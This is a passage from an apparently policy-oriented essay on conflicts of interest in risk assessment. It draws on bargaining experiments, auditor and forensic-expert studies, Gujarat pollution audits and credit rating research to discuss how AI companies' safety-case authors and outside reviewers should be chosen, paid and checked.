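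With these numbers, halving the author's bias works better than replacing the author, because it prevents about as many bad releases as either outsider and blocks hardly any safe models. This is a reason to change how authors are paid as well as who reviews them. Averaging the author's and reviewer's estimates also gives a lower squared error than either alone, provided that their random errors are unrelated. A reviewer who works from the author's tests will share some of the author's errors, so averaging will help less.

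Outside reviewers can know things that a safety case's author does not. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that auditors who work with several developers can recognise patterns across them that an author at one company may be unable to see.

Research on forecasting is relevant to whether adding reviewers would help. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) uses data from forecasting tournaments to split forecasters' accuracy into bias, information and noise. Training, teamwork and picking out the best forecasters all improved accuracy, each partly by reducing noise. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (2021), by the same researchers, found that simply averaging forecasts works almost entirely by reducing noise.

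Averaging reviewers' estimates does not remove a bias they share. Arbuzov calculates that if the biases of twelve evaluators have a correlation of 0.9, the group removes bias only about as well as 1.1 independent evaluators would. The group's random error still falls to 0.29 of a single member's. A large panel of people with the same training and friends at the company could therefore agree closely on a figure that is much too low.

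### What a reviewer can learn from the author

So far the author's bias has been a fixed number, which might be realistic for an author who is unaware of it. An author who misleads on purpose will adjust to whatever the reviewer does.

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed a situation in which a sender knows something that a receiver does not, and sends the receiver a message. The receiver then takes an action that affects both, and the two want somewhat different actions. The message itself does not affect either party's payoff, and the receiver cannot check it.

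Suppose a model's danger can lie anywhere from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The reviewer wants precautions that match the danger, and the author wants them 0.1 lower. If the reviewer believed exact figures, the author would understate the danger by 0.1. The reviewer would learn to add 0.1 back, the author would understate it by more, and soon the reviewer could infer nothing about the danger from exact figures.

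The author can still credibly report whether the danger is below or above 0.7. The reviewer then sets precautions at the middle of the reported range, which is 0.35 for "below" and 0.85 for "above". An author who knows that the danger is exactly 0.7 wants precautions of 0.6, which is equally far from 0.35 and 0.85, and so has no reason to lie. Authors on either side of 0.7 prefer the truthful message. If the author wanted precautions only 0.05 lower than the reviewer does, the author could credibly distinguish three ranges. At a difference of 0.25 or more, the reviewer learns nothing.

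Crawford and Sobel also showed that the receiver does better when the two sides' preferences are closer. This counts against relying on the reviewer's independence alone. A reviewer with no stake in the launch has preferences further from the author's than a manager with shares does, and so will learn less from the author's unsupported word. Reducing the author's stake would bring the author's preferences closer to the reviewer's.

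Models give a different result when the reviewer can check the evidence. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, by the economist Navin Kartik, contrasts Crawford and Sobel's approach with one that Grossman and Milgrom began in 1981, in which people can withhold information but cannot lie about it. Suppose an author has run one test, graded from A to E, and the reviewer knows the test took place. An author with an A will show it. If the reviewer sees nothing, the grade must be B or worse, so an author with a B will show that too. The same reasoning applies to C and D, so the reviewer can conclude that an author who shows nothing has an E.

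This reasoning fails when the reviewer doesn't know which tests the author ran, because silence might then mean that there was nothing to show. An author could run ten tests and present the seven most reassuring without saying anything false. Giving the reviewer a list of planned tests before running them would restore much of the pressure to disclose. Access to the company's internal records would also help restore it, and may be the greatest advantage of METR's new arrangement at Anthropic over a review of documents that the company selects.

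Review can also influence which tests an author runs. In a model by Deimen and Szalay (2017), an expert whose interests partly match the decision-maker's chooses what to find out. If the expert also makes the decision, they learn only what serves their own choice. If they must instead persuade the decision-maker, they know that such one-sided information will be discounted, so in some problems they gather evidence that is equally useful to both. In those problems the decision-maker does better by keeping the decision and listening to advice. By the same reasoning, an AI company's authors might test for threats that worry a reviewer if they needed the reviewer's agreement, but might not if the reviewer could only append comments.

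### Shopping for a reviewer

A company that can choose among reviewers can get a favourable estimate even if all of them are honest and have no stake in the answer. Suppose three unbiased reviewers each estimate a true risk of 2%, with a standard error of 1 in log-odds. The lowest of their estimates will on average be 0.85 below the true risk in log-odds, or about 0.87%. Choosing that estimate lowers the reported risk by nearly as much as the biased author did.

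Shopping for a reviewer also works against good reviewers. Arbuzov considers ten bidders for an item and finds that a bidder with a perfect estimate wins only about one auction in five hundred, because the other nine must all err in the same direction. A reviewer with a perfect estimate would have the same chance of being the most reassuring of ten. If some reviewers are consistently lenient, a company can also learn which ones they are and hire them again.

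In Skreta and Veldkamp's 2009 economic model of shopping for credit ratings, rating agencies report honestly, but borrowers publish only the ratings they like and some investors fail to allow for this. The noisier the ratings, the more a borrower can gain by shopping.

Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2012), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, modelled credit rating agencies that may lie. In their model, an agency announces its fee, examines an investment and proposes a rating of good or bad. The borrower then decides whether to buy the rating and publish it. Borrowers never buy bad ratings, so the agency earns its fee only for good ones. If it knowingly rates a bad investment as good and the investment defaults, investors find out and ignore the agency from then on.

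The rating agency lies when its fee is larger than the chance of default multiplied by the value of its future business. For example, if a bad investment defaults 10% of the time and the future business is worth $5 million, the agency lies for any fee above $500,000. This suggests that reputation would do little to restrain a reviewer of AI systems who is paid only for approving a release. If the disaster that would expose a false approval has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, a reviewer with $5 million of future business has an expected loss of only $5,000 from lying.

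In this model, competition between rating agencies can reduce the combined welfare of investors and borrowers. With two honest agencies, a borrower who gets one good and one bad rating buys only the good one, and trusting investors take it at face value. Combined welfare is then lower than with one honest agency, but still higher than with one that lies. If the borrower had to buy both ratings, the second would become useful again.

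Bolton and colleagues use the model to assess a 2008 agreement between New York's attorney general and the three main rating agencies, under which borrowers pay before the agency does its first analysis. Payment in advance removes the agency's reason to inflate a rating, because it keeps the money whatever it finds. The borrower can still suppress a bad rating and ask another agency, so the agency must also publish every rating a borrower has paid for.

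An agency paid a flat fee earns the same for careful and careless work, so it has little reason to be careful, and someone must also check its methods. Bolton and colleagues add that a borrower who keeps coming back can recreate the old incentive over time, even if each fee is flat.

This is why the right to choose the reviewer matters as much as who pays. An AI company could pay every evaluator a fixed sum in advance and still ask three of them for a private opinion, then publish only one. Dave and colleagues mention minimum conditions for independent evaluation that were proposed by evaluators. These conditions cover access to models, pay that depends on the result, and when an evaluator should step aside. To prevent shopping for a reviewer, a company would also have to disclose every reviewer it had approached, or let someone without a stake make the appointment.

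### Predictions

Agreement between an author and a reviewer says little about whether either is right. Arbuzov points out that a bias they share disappears from any comparison between them, and that finding it requires cases with known answers. Arbuzov's own model still lacks a bias measured on a real panel. Experiments, debt defaults and drilling results can supply the missing comparisons, and the models predict what they should show:

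- If people see the same evidence but gain from different answers, their estimates should differ in the direction of the gain.
- Among debts with the same rating, those whose rater gained more from a good rating should default more often. The model of Bolton and colleagues also predicts more inflation for large or regular clients and in booms, when a false rating is less likely to come to light.
- Shopping should be more common where rating methods are less precise, and investments with fewer published ratings should do worse, because some of the missing ratings were probably bad.
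- In an oil company, the optimizer's curse should make the prospects it drills disappoint more than the full set it considered. Motivated optimism should inflate the estimates for the whole set. An independent team should reduce the second error, but the first will remain unless the team corrects for selection.
- Internal auditors whose next job depends on the managers they examine should be more lenient than auditors with the same pay and different prospects.
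- Reviewers with little access should make larger errors in both directions. If their errors nearly all favour the company, poor access alone is not the explanation, unless the company chose what they saw.

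## Experiments that assign incentives at random

Suppose an AI company's staff, who own shares in it, put a risk at 1%, and outside reviewers, who own none, put it at 3%. The two groups could disagree even if nobody owned shares, because people who think AI is fairly safe may be more willing to work for an AI company, and people who worry about it may prefer to become reviewers.

Researchers can rule out this explanation by deciding at random who gains from which answer. The groups then differ only by chance in temperament, training and earlier opinions. If they read the same evidence and their estimates still differ by more than chance would allow, the cause must be the position they were assigned. The difference shows that at least one group is wrong, but researchers can't tell which unless they know the right answer.

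Many of these experiments concern the law, where self-selection is an obvious problem. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, notes that real lawyers' predictions tend to favour their own clients, but lawyers also choose which side to work for.

### Litigants who read the same file

In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and Camerer gave pairs of people 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000 after a collision. One person in each pair played the motorcyclist and the other the driver, and they had 30 minutes to agree on a settlement. Both knew that they had the same testimony and that a judge had already ruled on it. Before bargaining, each person guessed the judge's award, and anyone who came within $5,000 of it earned an extra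 dollar. The judge had awarded $30,560.

The researchers varied only when people learned their roles. In pairs that learned them before reading the file, the motorcyclist's guess was on average $18,555 higher than the driver's, and 28% of the pairs failed to settle. The other pairs read the file and made their guesses first, then learned their roles just before they began to bargain. Their guesses differed by $6,936, which must be chance because nobody knew their role yet. Only 6% of these pairs failed to settle.

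All the pairs had the same money at stake once they started bargaining, so the bias seems to arise while people read and weigh the evidence. *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006), a set of lecture notes on these experiments, gives the hypothesis behind the design, which is that it is easier to process information in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate afterwards. An AI company's staff already know who employs them, but a reviewer could still read the raw test results and write down an estimate before seeing the author's figure or hearing what the launch team hopes for.

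The size of this effect is uncertain. *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. People who knew their roles from the start again settled less often, but the effect was much smaller than in the original. A Bayesian analysis of the new data favoured no effect, though Hippel and Hoeppner still judge the replication a success. They also found that how people weighed the legal arguments could fully explain the lower settlement rate, which is consistent with the bias entering during reading.

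Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, used the same lawsuit to look for a way to reduce the bias. They paired 98 business students, who earned money or course credit for guessing the award accurately. About half had to list the weaknesses of their own case before guessing. In these pairs, the two sides' guesses differed by $4,676, compared with $21,783 in the other pairs, and 96% settled, compared with 65% of the others. Only 23 pairs listed weaknesses, so the data would also fit a true remaining gap of about $17,000, and the exercise may have reduced the bias without removing it.

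Telling people about the bias had failed in the researchers' earlier work. People who heard about it expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves. A company that wants to improve its authors' estimates would therefore do better to make them write out the strongest evidence against their own safety case than to lecture them on bias. It could do this without an independent reviewer.

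### Taking a side without a financial stake

In the lawsuit experiments, the motorcyclist and the driver each stood to gain money if their side did well. Spamann tested whether a role can bias people who gain nothing from it. In a classroom exercise, 391 law students acted as the government's lawyer, the defendant's lawyer or a judge in a mock Supreme Court hearing on insider trading. Afterwards they predicted anonymously who would win the real case. More than half of those who had argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with less than 20% of those who had argued for the defendant. The students who had played judges fell in between.

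Most of the students had spent 40 minutes or less on the case. In two of the six semesters, Spamann reminded a random half of the class to answer as neutral observers and no longer as advocates. The reminder had no detectable effect.

The bias can also persist after someone leaves the role. In *Role Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glockner, 2014), lay people sketched arguments for the prosecution or the defence, and their later judgements still favoured that side. An AI company should therefore be wary of moving someone straight from a launch team to an assurance team, because they may keep the launch team's view of the evidence even if their pay no longer depends on the launch.

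### Auditors' private judgements

In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (2010), Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman tested whether professionals resist this kind of pressure. They asked 139 auditors at one of the four largest accounting firms to judge five accounting problems with no clear answer. Some were told to act as a company's external auditor, and others as an auditor for an investor considering buying a stake in it. Those acting for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those acting for the investor.

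The gap is modest, but these auditors had unusual reasons to be careful. Their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias", and they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that closed after it was convicted of obstructing justice.

A second experiment separated what people say to a client from what they believe. It involved 112 people, mostly young adults, in groups of four: a buyer and a seller of a fictional company, and an adviser to each. All four read the same information. After advising their clients, the advisers gave the experimenter a private valuation of the company. A panel of eight professors had valued it at $14 million, and advisers earned an extra $3 if their private valuation was within $3 million of that figure.

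The sellers' advisers privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. The advisers probably believed these figures, because they had a reason to be accurate and their clients would never see the valuations. They also underestimated how much their role had influenced them. The buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their valuations by $130,000 on average, but those valuations were $4.2 million below the professors' figure.

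Paying for accuracy did not remove the bias in this experiment or in the lawsuit experiments. It may have reduced the bias, but the researchers offered everyone a bonus, so there was no group without one for comparison.

Moore and colleagues also varied how the advisers earned their main fee. Some received a flat fee, some a share of the client's gains, and some the chance of future business from the client. The schemes had no detectable effect on private valuations, and even advisers on a flat fee favoured their clients. But with only 56 advisers spread across three schemes, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate effect.

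The prospect of future business did change what the advisers told their clients. Advisers with that prospect endorsed the client's own valuation unchanged only 17% of the time, compared with about half the time under the other schemes. Two-thirds of the changes they suggested moved the valuation further in the client's favour. The number of objections a reviewer raises is therefore a poor measure of the reviewer's independence.

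In a third experiment, every adviser received a flat fee, and the researchers varied how well advisers and clients knew each other. Private valuations again differed by side, at $16.5 million and $11.3 million. Advisers who never met their clients appeared less biased than the rest, but the difference could have been due to chance. More than half of the advisers bet that their private valuations were within $1.5 million of the professors', but only a quarter were right.

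These results complicate the case for structural independence. If a company barred its risk assessors from owning shares, they would lose their financial stake but still belong to the side that wants to launch, so whom they report to may matter as much as how they are paid.

### Forensic experts

Courts ask psychologists and psychiatrists how likely an offender is to commit another crime, and the prosecution and the defence often each hire their own expert. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Adversarial Bias Among Forensic Psychologists* (2013) distinguishes three kinds of expert who might favour the side that pays: a "hired gun", someone who unconsciously leans towards that side, and someone whose sincere but unusual views happen to suit it. Court records can't show which kind an expert is, because lawyers, as the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* explains, look for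 experts who they think will support their case.

Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues avoided this problem by deceiving experts about who had hired them, as they describe in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013). They recruited 118 experienced forensic psychologists and psychiatrists by offering free training, and paid 108 of them to score the files of the same four offenders. They led some experts to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Since no lawyer had picked the experts for their views, outliers should have been equally common on both sides.

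The experts used two standard instruments. The Psychopathy Checklist-Revised requires them to rate 20 traits and behaviours, such as lack of remorse. The Static-99R mostly adds up recorded facts, such as the offender's age and earlier convictions. Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores. The largest gap between the two sides was 0.85 standard deviations. With a gap that large, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time.

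The gaps were larger on the checklist than on the Static-99R, which leaves less to the expert's judgement. This supports deciding what test results will mean before anyone sees them.

The size of the gap also suggests a more realistic bias for the author in the earlier example. That author had a bias of two standard errors and passed a model with a true risk of 2% through a 1% threshold 72% of the time. An unbiased author would pass it 8% of the time. If the forensic experts' largest gap came entirely from one side, an author with the same relative bias would pass it 29% of the time. If both sides contributed equally, the figure would be 16%. So a bias of the size found in real experts can double or triple the number of bad releases near the threshold, but it causes far fewer than the bias in the example.

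According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, the researchers sent the experts their scores to let them compare themselves with the other participants, but the experts still thought the problem lay with other people.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that changed the incentives of working auditors and measured whether their reports became more accurate. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat had required many industrial plants to submit a yearly audit of their air and water pollution. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Safeguards existed on paper. An auditor could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose its certificate for filing a false report.

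The regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about $480 for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about $800. Auditors were probably inventing some of their readings.

The experiment covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to submit these audits, and lasted two years. The researchers randomly chose 233 plants for a reformed system with four parts:

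- **Assignment:** The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- **Fixed pay:** Auditors received a flat fee of about $900 from a central pool, enough to cover proper measurements and a small profit. Anthropic has suggested pooled funding for AI evaluators too.
- **Back-checks:** Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
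- **Pay for accuracy:** In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors earned $700 per audit and the most accurate half $1,050.

The other 240 plants kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the researchers also back-checked a sample of these plants, without telling the auditors in advance or using the results to set their pay.

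Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a harmful air pollutant, while the back-checks found that 59% did. Most of the reported readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit. The back-checks found few plants in that range, which is evidence against the innocent explanation that plants were cleaning up only as much as the law demands.

| Particulate readings just below the limit | Auditors' reports | Back-checks |
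|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit, though their readings were only 0.3 standard deviations too low on average. As in the model of a biased author, a fairly small average error did a lot of damage because it moved readings across a threshold.

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80% and the average understatement by nearly 70%. Auditors at reformed plants still reported too many particulate readings just below the limit, so the reform didn't end false reporting.

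In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's readings under the two systems and found them 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at reformed plants than at ordinary ones. The same firms reported differently depending on who chose and paid them and whether anyone checked their work, so more honest people taking the reformed jobs cannot explain the improvement.

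About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the reform than at the others. Nearly all the reduction came from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations, so accurate reports gave only the worst polluters a strong reason to clean up. By the same logic, a more accurate risk estimate will change an AI company's behaviour only if someone acts on it.

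The pollution result is less secure than the result on reporting, because a few very dirty plants under the old system accounted for much of the measured reduction. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, though they had good evidence that the extreme readings were real.

### What each part of the reform contributed

Duflo and colleagues introduced the reform as a package. They had too few plants to test each part separately, and they expected some parts to fail on their own. The experiment therefore shows that the package worked but provides weaker evidence on its parts.

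The best evidence concerns pay for accuracy. Reported pollution at reformed plants fell during the first year as the plants cleaned up. When pay for accuracy began, reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to that trend, while reports under the old system stayed flat. But the researchers did not choose at random which auditors would receive this pay. They also showed auditors how accurate their first-year readings had been, and that feedback may have contributed to the jump. Auditors at reformed plants had reported higher pollution from the start, so the other three parts of the reform must have had some effect without explicit pay for accuracy.

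Back-checks may have worked on their own. Auditors at ordinary plants reported more accurately after they discovered that someone had re-measured their readings, though the researchers call this evidence tentative. If the effect is real, an AI company's safety case authors might take more care knowing that an outside team would repeat a random sample of their tests.

Higher pay alone probably did little to make auditors more truthful. A firm that worked under both systems had the extra income whichever plant it was auditing, but it was more truthful only at the reformed plants. Without checks, auditors could also have kept the extra money and continued to invent readings.

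The experiment did not separately estimate the effect of random assignment. The argument for random assignment is that if plants could still choose their auditors, auditors with a reputation for leniency would continue to win business, regardless of the fee or the number of back-checks. Models of credit ratings include the same problem of shopping for a reviewer.

The reform cost about $1,300 per plant, including the plants' cleanup spending, and the researchers tentatively put its benefits at $7,300. They warn that the effects might fade over time, for example if the people doing the back-checks began to collude with the auditors. The regulator was also unusually cooperative, approving the reforms and taking part in the study team, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*. The researchers suggest assignments of more than one year where a reviewer needs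 a long time to learn a client's business. That would suit AI evaluators, who need time to understand a company's models and tests.

Reporting improved greatly in Gujarat, but people in the laboratory experiments remained biased even when they were paid for accuracy. The results probably differed because the two settings involved different errors. Many Gujarat auditors knew that their readings were false, and someone who misreports on purpose can stop when lying no longer pays. The advisers in Moore and colleagues' experiments seem to have believed their valuations, so honesty alone would not have corrected them. An AI company's risk estimates depend heavily on judgement, so their errors are more likely to resemble the advisers'. A similar reform might therefore help less than it did in Gujarat, unless it also kept reviewers from identifying with the company.

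### Disclosure

Disclosing a conflict of interest to readers is cheaper than removing it. In *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002), which Martin summarises, Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore argued that disclosure could backfire, because investors cannot tell how much to discount the audit and the auditor may become more biased.

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports an experiment in which people guessed the value of the coins in a jar that they could see only briefly and from a distance. An adviser who had examined the jar more closely sent each of them a suggestion. Advisers who were paid for accurate guesses suggested about $16 on average. Those who were paid for high guesses suggested about $20 when the guessers didn't know about this incentive, and about $24 when they did. Guessers who knew discounted the advice, but too little to offset the extra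 exaggeration.

One explanation is that advisers feel freer to exaggerate once they have warned readers about a conflict of interest. They may also expect readers to discount what they say. Disclosure can work better when advisers are able to avoid the conflict. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein found that advisers who would have to disclose a conflict often chose to avoid it.

This suggests that if AI companies published how many shares each safety case author owns, the disclosure would be most useful if authors could also sell those shares or step aside. Readers who learned only that an author owned $5 million in shares would still not know how far to raise the author's risk estimate.

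### Are the stakes too small?

Autor lists low stakes among the weaknesses of the lawsuit experiments, along with inexperienced participants and the chance that people behave as they think the researchers want. A student who can earn a dollar for a good guess may not try very hard, whereas an auditor or an AI researcher could lose a career over a bad one. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that none of their participants risked punishment for fraud.

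But higher stakes also give people more to gain from the favourable answer. Moore and colleagues argue that the rewards for pleasing a client are usually immediate and clear, while the penalties for a bad judgement are distant and uncertain. The same is true for AI company staff who own shares.

Experience and real money did not eliminate the bias elsewhere. The forensic experts were practising professionals who believed they were working on real cases. In Gujarat, false reports were common under the old system even though auditors risked their certificates and plants risked closure. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) also reviews a field study of pay negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. The study found self-serving views of fairness among the people involved, although it did not assign their sides at random.

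The objection weakens precise estimates of the bias more than it weakens the case that the bias exists. A gap of $8 million between two groups of advisers to a fictional company doesn't show how far a shareholder will understate the risk of a real AI model. To measure that directly, an experimenter would have to hand out millions of dollars in shares at random. For stakes of this size, the available evidence comes from the records of real markets, where people chose their own jobs and researchers must find other ways to separate the effect of the incentive from differences between the people.

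## Credit rating agencies: statistical studies of analysts and fees

The three largest credit rating agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, publish their ratings as letter grades. On S&P's scale, AAA is the safest grade and D means the borrower has defaulted. Each step between neighbouring grades is a notch. BBB− is the lowest "investment grade" rating, and many funds and insurers can hold only a little debt rated below it. A one-notch error at that line can therefore matter far more than one elsewhere, much as an error in an AI risk estimate can matter more near a danger threshold.

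Researchers can check credit ratings against what happened, because borrowers eventually repay or default. AI risk estimates lack such a record. Two agencies also often rate the same bond at the same time. If one of them gains more from a good rating, comparing their ratings closely resembles the lawsuit experiments, in which people with different interests read the same file.

### How an agency makes a rating

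An agency's client is usually the issuer, the borrower that issues the bonds. A lead analyst studies the issuer's finances, often with a computer model, and recommends a grade to a committee of colleagues. The committee votes, and the agency publishes the result. Analysts then monitor the debt and change the grade if the risk changes. For securitised debt, which is backed by pools of loans such as mortgages, Moody's gives this later work to a separate surveillance team.

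Both rating agencies and their analysts can have conflicts of interest. The agency wants the issuer's business, and the issuer typically pays only if the agency publishes the rating (Efing and Hau, 2015, *Structured Debt Ratings*). An analyst may want a bonus that grows with the agency's revenue, or a job with one of its clients. A committee can outvote an analyst who hopes for a job with a client, but its members share the agency's interest in keeping that client.

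### Fees from issuers

Investors used to pay for bond ratings. Moody's began charging issuers instead in 1970, and S&P followed in 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the ratings that the two agencies gave the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's. After S&P switched, its ratings rose and no longer differed from Moody's.

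A recession or boom would have affected both agencies, so it can't explain why the gap closed. Jiang and colleagues found that S&P's ratings rose only for bonds with higher expected fees or lower credit quality, where the conflict of interest was greater. If S&P had relaxed its standards in 1974 for some unrelated reason, its ratings should have risen for all bonds. The study can't show which agency had been right before the switch, because S&P may have been too strict when investors were paying.

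Efing and Hau tested whether agencies favour their largest clients. They studied structured debt, in which a bank pools loans and sells claims on the pool in slices of differing risk, called tranches. A few banks issue most of this debt and return to the same agencies, so losing one client can be expensive for an agency. The sample contained 672 deals, mostly European, that 157 issuers sold between 1999 and 2011.

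For each deal, Efing and Hau converted an agency's grades into the extra interest that investors typically demand on debt with those grades. They estimated how this figure varied with the amount of business the issuer gave the agency in the surrounding year. They compared each issuer only with itself, and allowed for cash reserves, guarantees and late payments on the loans.

An issuer that gave an agency about four times as much business received ratings that implied extra interest about a third lower. The paper gives 41%, but that figure is a difference in logarithms treated as a percentage. For the average deal, the reduction was only three or four hundredths of a percentage point, since most of each deal had the top rating anyway. The effect was larger for complex deals and, as Bolton and colleagues' model predicts, in the boom years of 2004 to 2006.

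The causation could also run the other way, with an issuer giving more business to an agency because it already likes the agency's ratings. The issuer would then be shopping for a reviewer, and the agency need not have changed its grades to please anyone. Both explanations are bad for investors, but they call for different remedies. Separating analysts from sales staff could reduce favours to existing clients, but would do little to stop issuers from seeking out a lenient agency.

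### Ratings and later defaults

Baghai and Becker used data from India, where regulators began requiring agencies in 2010 to disclose whether they sold other services to the issuers they rated. Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest* summarises the results. Agencies that sold an issuer other services rated its debt an average of 0.3 notches higher than other agencies rated the same debt, equivalent to raising three ratings in ten by one notch. The gap was larger when the fees for those services were larger. The gap alone doesn't show which agency's ratings were wrong, but comparing the ratings with defaults can.

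Baghai and Becker found that, in each broad rating category, companies that the rating agency also advised defaulted more often within a year than other companies, especially just below investment grade. An agency might know its advisory clients better and have good reasons to rate them higher, but then they should default no more often than other companies with the same grade. The default rates are stronger evidence of bias than a gap between two ratings, because they show that the more generous ratings were also less accurate.

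*Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) reports that rating agencies have argued that inaccurate ratings were confined to securitised products and were caused by those products' complexity. The studies using evidence from the 1970s and from India count against this defence, since neither depends on complex securities. Efing and Hau's results show that complexity still matters, but this may be partly because it makes a favour harder to detect.

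Griffin and Tang (2012) examined where judgement entered the ratings of 916 collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), deals typically backed by a pool of other debt securities or loans. A major agency used a computer model to calculate how much of each CDO deserved a AAA rating, but it often gave AAA ratings to a larger share. These adjustments tended to be largest where the model's AAA share was smallest. Efing and Hau report that larger adjustments led to more severe downgrades later, whereas the adjusted deals should have held up well if the analysts had known something that was missing from the model. A follow-up study found that the adjustments were larger when the agency faced more competition.

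An AI company could run a similar check on the staff who write its safety cases. Before testing a model, it could write down what each possible result would imply about the risk, and afterwards record every adjustment and the reason for it. A reviewer could then see whether the adjustments nearly always favoured release, even if no catastrophe had ever occurred.

Griffin and Tang also found in 2011 that S&P's division for new ratings applied lower standards than the division that monitored existing ones. The first division had to win the issuer's business, while the second began its work after the deal was done. This suggests that employees, including those on internal assurance teams, can be stricter than their colleagues if no sale depends on their answer. In a safety case, however, a check is most useful before release, when the pressure is greatest.

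### Moody's after its stock market listing

Moody's became a separate listed company in 2000. Employees later told Congress that the company then pushed them to focus on revenue and market share. The economists Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou compared Moody's ratings with those of S&P, whose parent company was already listed. They found that Moody's ratings became more favourable to issuers after the listing, relative to S&P's, and that they were no better at predicting defaults.

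Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2015), in *Does it matter who owns Moody's?*, examined the company's ties to two shareholders, Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors, which together held about 23.5% of it between 2001 and 2010. Moody's rated the bonds of companies in which these shareholders had important investments more favourably than S&P did. The difference was larger when the shareholders held more of a company or had held it for longer. Kedia and colleagues could not explain the difference by the characteristics of the issuers or by better information at Moody's.

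The first result is a warning for AI companies that list their shares, although AI companies, unlike rating agencies, don't sell their judgements. The second applies to outside evaluators, who may own no shares in an AI company but have a major investor who does. Since 2013 the European Union has barred an agency from rating a company if a shareholder owns at least 10% of both. Evaluators of AI models could disclose their large owners and donors for the same reason.

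### Fees from investors

Returning to the old system, in which investors pay for ratings, might remove issuers' pressure on the agencies. Cornaggia and Cornaggia (2013) compared Moody's with Rapid Ratings, an agency paid by its subscribers. Rapid Ratings' ratings were more accurate than Moody's and changed sooner.

But investors can want inflated ratings too. Regulators often require an insurer or bank to hold more capital against debt with a lower rating, while riskier debt pays more interest. A bond with a good rating and a high yield therefore appeals to an investor even if the rating is wrong. In *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, Fazeli (2020) found that the Egan-Jones Rating Company, whose clients are investors, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields.

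A payer is a safe choice only if it wants an accurate answer. A government that hopes to attract AI companies, or a pooled fund that the companies control, might prefer AI evaluations that understate risk. A payer that gains from alarming findings could bias evaluations toward overstating it.

### Analysts who take jobs with clients

An analyst may hope to work for a client even if the agency's fee is well designed. In *Revolving Doors on Wall Street*, Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016) studied analysts who left rating agencies for companies they had rated. They compared each analyst's ratings of the future employer with other agencies' ratings of the same company, both in the period leading up to the move and before it. The analysts inflated their ratings of the future employer before changing jobs, and those ratings became less informative about market measures of its credit quality.

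The analysts did not inflate their ratings of other companies, so the companies that hired them had probably not just chosen people who were optimistic about everyone. The inflation still need not have been a deliberate bid for a job, because an analyst might have come to admire a company and wanted to work there for that reason.

Kempf (2020), in *The job rating game*, reached a more favourable conclusion about such job moves. Kempf studied 245 Moody's analysts and 24,406 of their ratings of securitised debt from 2000 to 2009. Of these analysts, 27% later joined a prestigious investment bank that arranged deals for Moody's to rate. Kempf measured an analyst's accuracy by how much Moody's later had to correct the initial rating. The surveillance team made those corrections, so the analysts could not easily hide their mistakes.

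An analyst whose accuracy was one standard deviation above average was 78% more likely to get one of the bank jobs, an increase of 5.5 percentage points. The result also held when Kempf measured accuracy by investors' actual losses.

Banks might just have hired analysts who were already good at their work. To test whether the prospect of a bank job made analysts more accurate, Kempf looked for times when an analyst's chances of getting one changed for outside reasons, such as when banks suddenly changed how many people they were hiring, or when colleagues who had started at Moody's in the same year but rated different securities left for a bank. When the chance of a bank job rose by one standard deviation, the same analyst's accuracy improved by 38% to 44%.

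Kempf also found signs of favours. Being optimistic about a bank's deal improved an analyst's chance of a job at that bank, although optimism did not improve their chances with banks in general. The two studies are compatible because an analyst can work carefully across hundreds of ratings to impress the whole industry and still be lenient to a client that might soon offer them a job.

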